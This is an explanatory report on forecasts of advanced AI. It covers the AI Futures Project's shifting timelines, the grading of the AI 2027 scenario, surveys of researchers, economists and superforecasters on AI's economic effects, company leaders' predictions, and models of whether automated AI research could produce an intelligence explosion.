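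The AC milestone is also hard to verify. A reader of the blog pointed out that no company will ever have to choose between losing all its engineers and giving up AI, so people could disagree for years about whether AC had arrived. The group acknowledged this weakness but said the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its authors' median forecasts for AGI, which it defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 figures below apply the change the group announced that month.

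| When the forecast was made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates moved later in 2025 mainly because the group improved its model. With Lifland's settings, the new version predicted a superhuman coder up to five years later than the old version did. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had mostly ignored diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, treating experiments as a separate input added another, and revised settings accounted for the rest.

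After these changes, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's AC median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. METR's new test and newly measured models had led them to estimate that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the horizon required for AC from three years to one. Under his median settings, superintelligence followed about a year after AC, in mid-2029.

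The forecasts changed only slightly in August, despite the two new methods. Kokotajlo accepted the model's AC date almost unchanged and gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland again moved the model's AC date later, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, but shortened the takeoff because AI might also speed up the design and production of chips. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

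The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In the model, an AC comes first, so it would probably arrive by the end of that year too. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

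Public benchmark scores were also higher than the August model implied. Its starting score of 161 on the ECI and growth rate of 15 points a year would have given about 165 in early November, but the record that month was 174.

Within 20 months, these forecasters moved their dates several years later and then several years earlier. Every new median fell inside the range Lifland gave in December 2025, so the changes don't show that the range was wrong. But a median can move by more than a year in a few months, and most governments need longer than that to pass a law.

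### Comparing *AI 2027* with events

The group also checks its forecasts by comparing the *AI 2027* scenario with what has happened since. It expresses the actual pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so a change that takes a year instead of the predicted six months gives a pace of 50%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace of progress in 2025 at about 65% of what AI 2027 predicted and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70–90%. The group calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75% and in early 2028 at 60%.

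The scenario's section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and its authors reasonably count that prediction as a success. They also predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind the American leader, and the gap on the ECI was about seven months.

Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as the authors could tell, China had not merged its AI companies' projects into a national effort. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the predicted security level, which would protect a company against major criminal groups and its own disgruntled employees. Their largest numerical error was predicting that AI would become more prominent in public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI software research overall when the scenario began.

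The people who wrote the scenario also graded it and decided which predictions to count. The August assessment dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. But the predictions were public and numerical, so anyone can repeat the grading with different weights. For example, public opinion has little to do with how fast AI improves, and leaving it out would raise the estimated pace.

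A pace below 100% is compatible with November's finding that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The grades measure how far AI has come since 2025, while the November estimate measures how fast it is moving now. AI can be behind the scenario overall and still be progressing faster than the scenario requires.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The condition that the group attached to its dates in August excludes deliberate slowdowns, such as a law against large training runs or a company's decision to wait. The dates still account for practical obstacles that limit what companies can do, such as a shortage of chips. The group considers this more informative than mixing a technical forecast with guesses about politics.

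If a forecast leaves out politics, a reader can account for it by multiplying the forecast probability by the chance that no political slowdown prevents the milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 without a slowdown, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The reader's probability should be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

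The condition also provides a baseline for judging policies that would slow AI down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses "pacing", or controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified level of capability. The August version of the model explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, partly so the group can estimate the effects of such policies.

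Delaying one large training run does not necessarily delay dangerous capabilities by the same amount of time. If researchers continue smaller-scale work during the delay, the next model can still benefit from any improvements they find.

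## What experts, forecasters and company leaders expect

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who have worked on the same model for years. Larger groups of researchers, economists and forecasters have mostly expected advanced AI to arrive later and to change the economy less. They have tended to underestimate how fast AI's abilities would improve, but their forecasts of small economic effects have held up so far.

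### AI researchers

Grace and colleagues collected survey answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's, and the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027. Sarma and colleagues note that the median for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

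The 69-year gap between those two medians appears to come largely from wording. People asked about tasks might picture a model that writes and codes better every year, while people asked about occupations might picture surgeons and judges and wonder when a machine could replace the last of them. Sarma and colleagues say that different framings can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years even with a single definition.

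Survey results also depend on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each set of answers and decide how to combine the curves. Averaging the curves from both questions would put the median between 2047 and 2116, so the familiar 2047 figure depends on leaving out the people who answered about occupations.

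AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a fourth survey, from 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the survey's median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff may know more about unreleased models, or people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies. Either way, a survey of conference authors would probably give different dates from a survey of company staff.

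### Economists, superforecasters and the public

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments. Everyone gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

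- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal and cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

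An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress (47.4% moderate and 14.0% rapid) and a 38.6% chance of slow progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%.

Respondents then made unconditional forecasts of the US economy, which took everything into account, and conditional forecasts, which assumed that a given scenario had come true. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2050, with the two kinds of AI professional combined as "AI experts". The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

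| Group | Annual growth, unconditional | Annual growth, rapid | Participation, unconditional | Participation, rapid | Wealth of richest tenth, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 80% |

In 2025, growth was averaging 2.4% and participation was 62.6%. The richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023. The economists' rapid scenario is a large but not unprecedented change from these figures. Growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and wealth was as concentrated in the late 1930s as in the scenario. No group's median came close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI consider possible.

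Economists expected the typical household to gain even as workers' share of output shrank. In their rapid scenario, the labour share falls from about 55% to 45% by 2050, but median household income reaches $100,000 after inflation, compared with $93,175 in their unconditional forecast. AI experts expected more growth than economists did, but a lower labour share (40%) and a lower median income ($95,000).

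Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the economists' rapid scenario. Labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower in that scenario than in the slow one, a difference of about 11 million out of 270 million adults, which they round down. The estimate is rough because it treats the slow scenario as an economy without AI's effects.

It may seem odd that economists expected considerable AI progress but almost no change in growth. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate and 3.3% in the rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

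2.0 × 0.386 + 2.6 × 0.474 + 3.3 × 0.140 ≈ 2.5

which matches their unconditional forecast. The low figure follows partly from thinking rapid progress unlikely, but mostly from expecting even rapid progress to add little by 2030. The reason economists gave most often was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity measurably. Economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

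The economists considered a wide range of outcomes around these medians possible. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full probability distributions, they found about a one in seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050 if progress was rapid. That would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

The sample is a weakness. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it could not correct for respondents' interest in AI. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends. Its prizes went to the best written explanations because nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050.

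### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues broke the variance in the forecasts down by source and reached the opposite conclusion.

If we pick a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from the range that forecaster considers possible, the outcome can vary for four reasons. The table gives the share of the economists' variance due to each. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

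| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Forecasters expect different outcomes in the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Forecasters disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance is ordinary uncertainty that forecasters share. Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement. For growth in 2030, disagreement accounts for 16.4 percentage points of the variance, of which 16.1 come from disagreement about the effects of AI and 0.3 from disagreement about its progress.

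This result depends on the economists' belief that the scenarios would have fairly similar effects. If growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. Among people who all expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same move would raise expected growth by 2.8 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who already accept that very capable AI would transform the economy, even if the economists in this survey mostly disagree about something else.

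Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about its effects. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, so they disagreed a lot about which of the two was more likely. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to explain most of the spread in growth forecasts.

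Two people can also imagine different AI when they read the same scenario. One might picture AI that barely qualifies as "rapid", and another something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues accept this but doubt that it matters much, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. A separate panel in February 2026 supports their conclusion. Its members thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

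If Karger and colleagues are right, a government that waits until AI's abilities are clear will still get conflicting advice about how AI will affect jobs and incomes.

### Which policies each group supports

The survey also asked whether the United States should adopt several policies. These are the shares in favour:

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
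| Retraining support of up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance at 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although the two groups' economic forecasts were fairly similar. Economists expected the guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other policy in the survey, so those who rejected it did not do so because they thought it would fail to create work. They expected the basic income to lower participation by two percentage points, and many also disliked the 15% value-added tax that would pay for it.

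Respondents gave their support without assuming any particular scenario, so the 71.8% figure doesn't show how many economists think retraining would be enough after a rapid takeoff. Several worried that rapid automation would overwhelm retraining programmes. Some thought rapid automation would make a basic income inevitable, and others thought governments would not act until AI had caused more disruption.

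### More recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, several of whose staff worked on the economic survey, also surveys a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel of 339 experts, who gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

In an early result from the panel, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, so the answers don't directly measure the probability of rapid progress. An expert who answered 23% could be certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid".

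In the April and May 2026 survey wave, the panel forecast whether and when AGI would arrive. AGI here meant a commercial AI system that outperforms a strong professional (better than 90% of their peers) on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

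The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the date with even odds overall is later. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which would put even odds overall in the late 2050s.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters on the panel raised their estimates of AI's importance in 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much. The average expert now sees a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity by then, and another 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a later wave, in which forecasters associated rapid progress with a ten-year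 rise in life expectancy.

The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines predictions from users of Metaculus, a website that anyone can join. The median forecast is that total US employment will rise 1% by 2027, then fall 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. Forecasters expect median wages to keep growing, the working week to shorten by about two hours by 2035, and unemployment among new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035.

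Metaculus users have much shorter timelines for general AI than the expert panel does. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's forecasts for both "weak" and "strong" AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even where the definition requires robotics. Forecasts on the site therefore put general AI around 2030 but employment only 4% lower in 2035. Different people may have answered the two sets of questions, and the AGI tests are narrower than the ability to do every job. Forecasters' comments on the hub also give reasons to expect a delay between general AI and job losses. One points out that photo-processing jobs took five years to fall by half after their technology became more or less obsolete. Another expects some jobs to survive until 2030 because one part of the work still needs a person, but predicts mass unemployment by 2035.

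### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders have made some of the boldest predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 6% unemployment in 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. OpenAI has an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said when he announced it that the dates could be quite wrong.

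Anthropic's most important prediction is about "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work for days or weeks without supervision. In March 2025 the company wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In its formal submission to the US government, it said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei had written in an earlier essay that they might take much longer. If the first statement means a 50% chance and the others mean 25%, a miss would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's forecasting than the first statement alone suggests.

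In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt explains how to test the prediction. He interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do virtually all of three kinds of work: AI research, remote scientific research at a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and remote white-collar jobs. The prediction fails if AI is obviously not capable of this by the start of July 2027. Automated AI research should be the easiest part to check.

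To avoid waiting that long, Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen before powerful AI arrives. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, which puts the arrival in March 2027.

| Date | What AI does inside the leading company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast; usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Makes them almost 3 times as fast; usually completes two-week tasks |
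| September 2026 | Makes them 5 times as fast; usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. Even if the June milestones arrived on time, Greenblatt planned to raise the probability only to about 15%, since AI might master engineering well before it could do everything else.

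Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. The trend Redwood Research published implied that AI would reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview had passed that by May. It is harder to tell whether AI met the later milestones. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made their coding four times as fast, which would be ahead of the June row. But Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI multiplied the work of AI researchers and engineers by only 1.7. METR's test becomes unreliable above 16 hours, and Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks, so the test can confirm success on day-long tasks but not on two-week ones.

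By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that AI could do virtually all of a leading company's research engineering. In Epoch AI's November trial, the strongest models still fell short of its standard for employees, which suggests that important gaps remained. Progress towards Anthropic's prediction therefore looks behind Greenblatt's schedule, but the prediction has not failed yet. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, though Greenblatt considers that a less demanding milestone than powerful AI.

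### Who has been right so far

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while experts had done somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In the spring wave of the expert panel, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

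Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they predict for six months' time will happen in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that four of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September had missed, including one by Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025. This is compatible with Todd's rule, since a prediction that comes true six months late is still a miss. The ledger is an anonymous site that selects the most attention-getting claims, so its failure rate may not be typical.

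Company leaders see results before anyone else does, but they also gain from optimism. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt argues that Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate progress and to describe its predictions as basically correct. He worries more about a failure to admit mistakes than about the bold predictions. Superforecasters have no product to sell, but they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions. Assuming that things will stay much the same is often a good strategy for those questions, but it works badly when a trend has just become steeper.

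The evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress is also more limited than it looks. Todd attributes many of the misses, including some of Todd's own, to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue could all have failed for that one reason, so they aren't independent tests. If progress slowed, the same forecasters might look well calibrated.

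Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This somewhat supports the economists' view that adoption takes time, but people who expect a sudden takeoff made much the same prediction for 2026. The two sides' forecasts differ most for the years after AI can do most of the research that improves it.

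## The argument that AI research could speed itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965. He considered a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

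That conclusion needs further assumptions. If the first machine designs a successor that is 20% better, and later generations improve by 10%, then 5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become even 50% better than the first. Whether the process explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next, and on how long each one takes.

Recent versions of the argument focus on software. Better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from AI improving software, with little growth in hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from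 the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the first AI systems able to do all of AI development could create far more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips.

### The feedback equation

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

When researchers apply it to AI, the symbols have these meanings:

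- **A** is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work a company gets from a given amount of computing power.
- **Ȧ** ("A-dot") is how fast A is rising.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** is how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
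- **β** is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, A grows by the same percentage each year with a constant research staff. If β is higher, the percentage shrinks as A rises.

If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is positive, growth slows. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because population growth has increased the number of researchers.

Once AI can do all the research, the labour no longer has to come from people. If C is the computing power that a company devotes to research, then L = C × A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

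Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The right side of the equation now includes A's effect on the supply of researchers as well as its effect on the difficulty of ideas. If C stays fixed, the outcome depends on the exponent, r = 1 + λ − β. The table shows the simplest case, Ȧ = A^r, with A starting at 1.

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
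| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

When r is 1, A grows exponentially. When r is 0.8, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is 1.2, that rate keeps rising and the curve has a vertical asymptote at time 5, meaning that A passes every finite value before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become literally infinite. Some limit missing from the equation must slow the growth before time 5, though A may have risen enormously by then.

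The values in the three columns are close at time 1 but more than a hundredfold apart at time 4, so rough early measurements could fit all three futures.

Some researchers use r for the ratio λ/β instead. The threshold is still one, because the ratio and the exponent 1 + λ − β both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, but the values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

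### Estimates of the return to research

The ratio is easier to estimate from history. If research labour and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that

λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates, as a baseline, that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, so doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This gain supplies 2.1 times as many AI researchers, slightly more than the next doubling requires.

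Tadepalli compares this estimate with others:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of AI models, mainly when running (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above one, but all the ranges except one extend below it. A small error in measuring past progress could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. The rate of efficiency progress is especially uncertain, with published estimates differing by a factor of ten.

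Using the higher estimates of the ratio, 1.2 to 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half. This assumes that the ratio stays in that range after full automation and that no other bottleneck appears.

Progress could also begin to accelerate while people still do part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the feedback loop would have to be for this to happen. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which improves the algorithms further. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause, and multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop.

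They tentatively estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using engineers' reported speed-ups, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. This is below the threshold, although they think the gain has been increasing.

### Several loops at once

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself may become self-sustaining when combined with others. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

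In an invented example with two sectors, software and chip design, a 1% improvement in either sector speeds up its own progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither sector reaches the 1% it needs to accelerate on its own. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, so together they accelerate. For unequal sectors, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, exceeds 1.

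In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, along with just 5% of the work in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. This result held even when AI could not yet do some tasks, as long as automation advanced fast enough. That condition matters a great deal because nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

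Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration on its own: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to work are also the slowest, because they depend on factories. If the software loop fails, an explosion might therefore still happen, but years later, which would give governments more time.

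### Experiments need chips

Historical estimates of λ/β attribute software progress to a growing number of researchers, but those researchers also had more and more chips. Experiments account for most of a company's research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips could spend much of their time waiting for experimental results.

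Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how much a fixed supply of chips could limit the speed-up. If computing power provides about two thirds of the input to research, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies total research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. This adjustment cuts the estimated return to about a third of its former value, below one.

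Their adjustment still lets extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips, though less and less effectively. If the two are harder to substitute, the chips impose a ceiling on the pace of progress. With equal weights on researchers and chips, a standard formula puts the greatest possible speed-up at

0.5^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that moves further below zero as substitution gets harder. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30-fold even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. With ρ = −1, the limit would be twofold.

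A bottleneck that capped the speed-up at 30-fold would still let a decade of software progress happen in four months, so it could stop an explosion only after AI had changed a great deal. With a twofold cap, the same progress would take five years. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips to try to estimate how well one substitutes for the other. Their results ranged from the two being good substitutes to companies needing them in fixed proportions, so they don't settle which cap is more realistic.

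According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) asks whether the rapid takeoff in *AI 2027* could happen. Josephson found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help the largest models most also take the most computing power to find and test. Experiments that use little computing power might therefore yield many small improvements but miss the important ones.

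### The time each cycle takes

In the feedback equation, progress is continuous, as though every discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice, a company has to design, train and test an improved system before using it. Training alone can take three months or more for the largest models. Ord calls the time needed to complete one loop the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

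If each generation of AI takes three months and adds the square of its predecessor's ability, an ability of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 within a year. This growth eventually outruns any exponential, but ability stays finite because only four finite steps fit into a year. Under the equivalent continuous equation, Ȧ = A² with time measured in generations, ability would reach infinity halfway through the first three months.

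Ord proves that an asymptote requires both ability that grows without limit and infinitely many cycles in a finite time. The cycles must therefore get shorter quickly, much as the doubling times do in the AI Futures Model's superexponential curve. If a cycle can't be shorter than some minimum time, there is no asymptote, however large the improvement in each cycle.

Even continuous growth can be faster than exponential without approaching an asymptote. The equation Ȧ = A × log A produces a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. This might happen if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to A and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. So a rising percentage growth rate, even from 10% to 20% to 30% a month, doesn't show that an asymptote is coming.

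Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. It would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens the research cycle, and settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle can't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off near some limit on ability. A measurement taken during the acceleration could not show how long that phase would last.

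Companies may be able to shorten the cycle. They can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again, and more efficient algorithms can reach a given level of ability with less training. Some changes to the software around a model take only seconds. Ord expects gains from the fastest cycles to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

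Even if AI ability cannot reach infinity in finite time, it could still improve fast enough to matter for policy. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, but Chan and colleagues use it for progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. A minimum time between AI generations rules out the first but not the second. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

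### Harder ideas and crowded research

In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress at the same rate has required more and more researchers. AI research has also used up some easy gains. For example, developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between the size of their models and the amount of data.

The feedback equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find through β, and an estimate of λ/β above one means that the extra researchers more than make up for this. But the estimates are based on past data, and the equation assumes that β stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some improvements have natural limits. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's potential, further work can at most double its speed.

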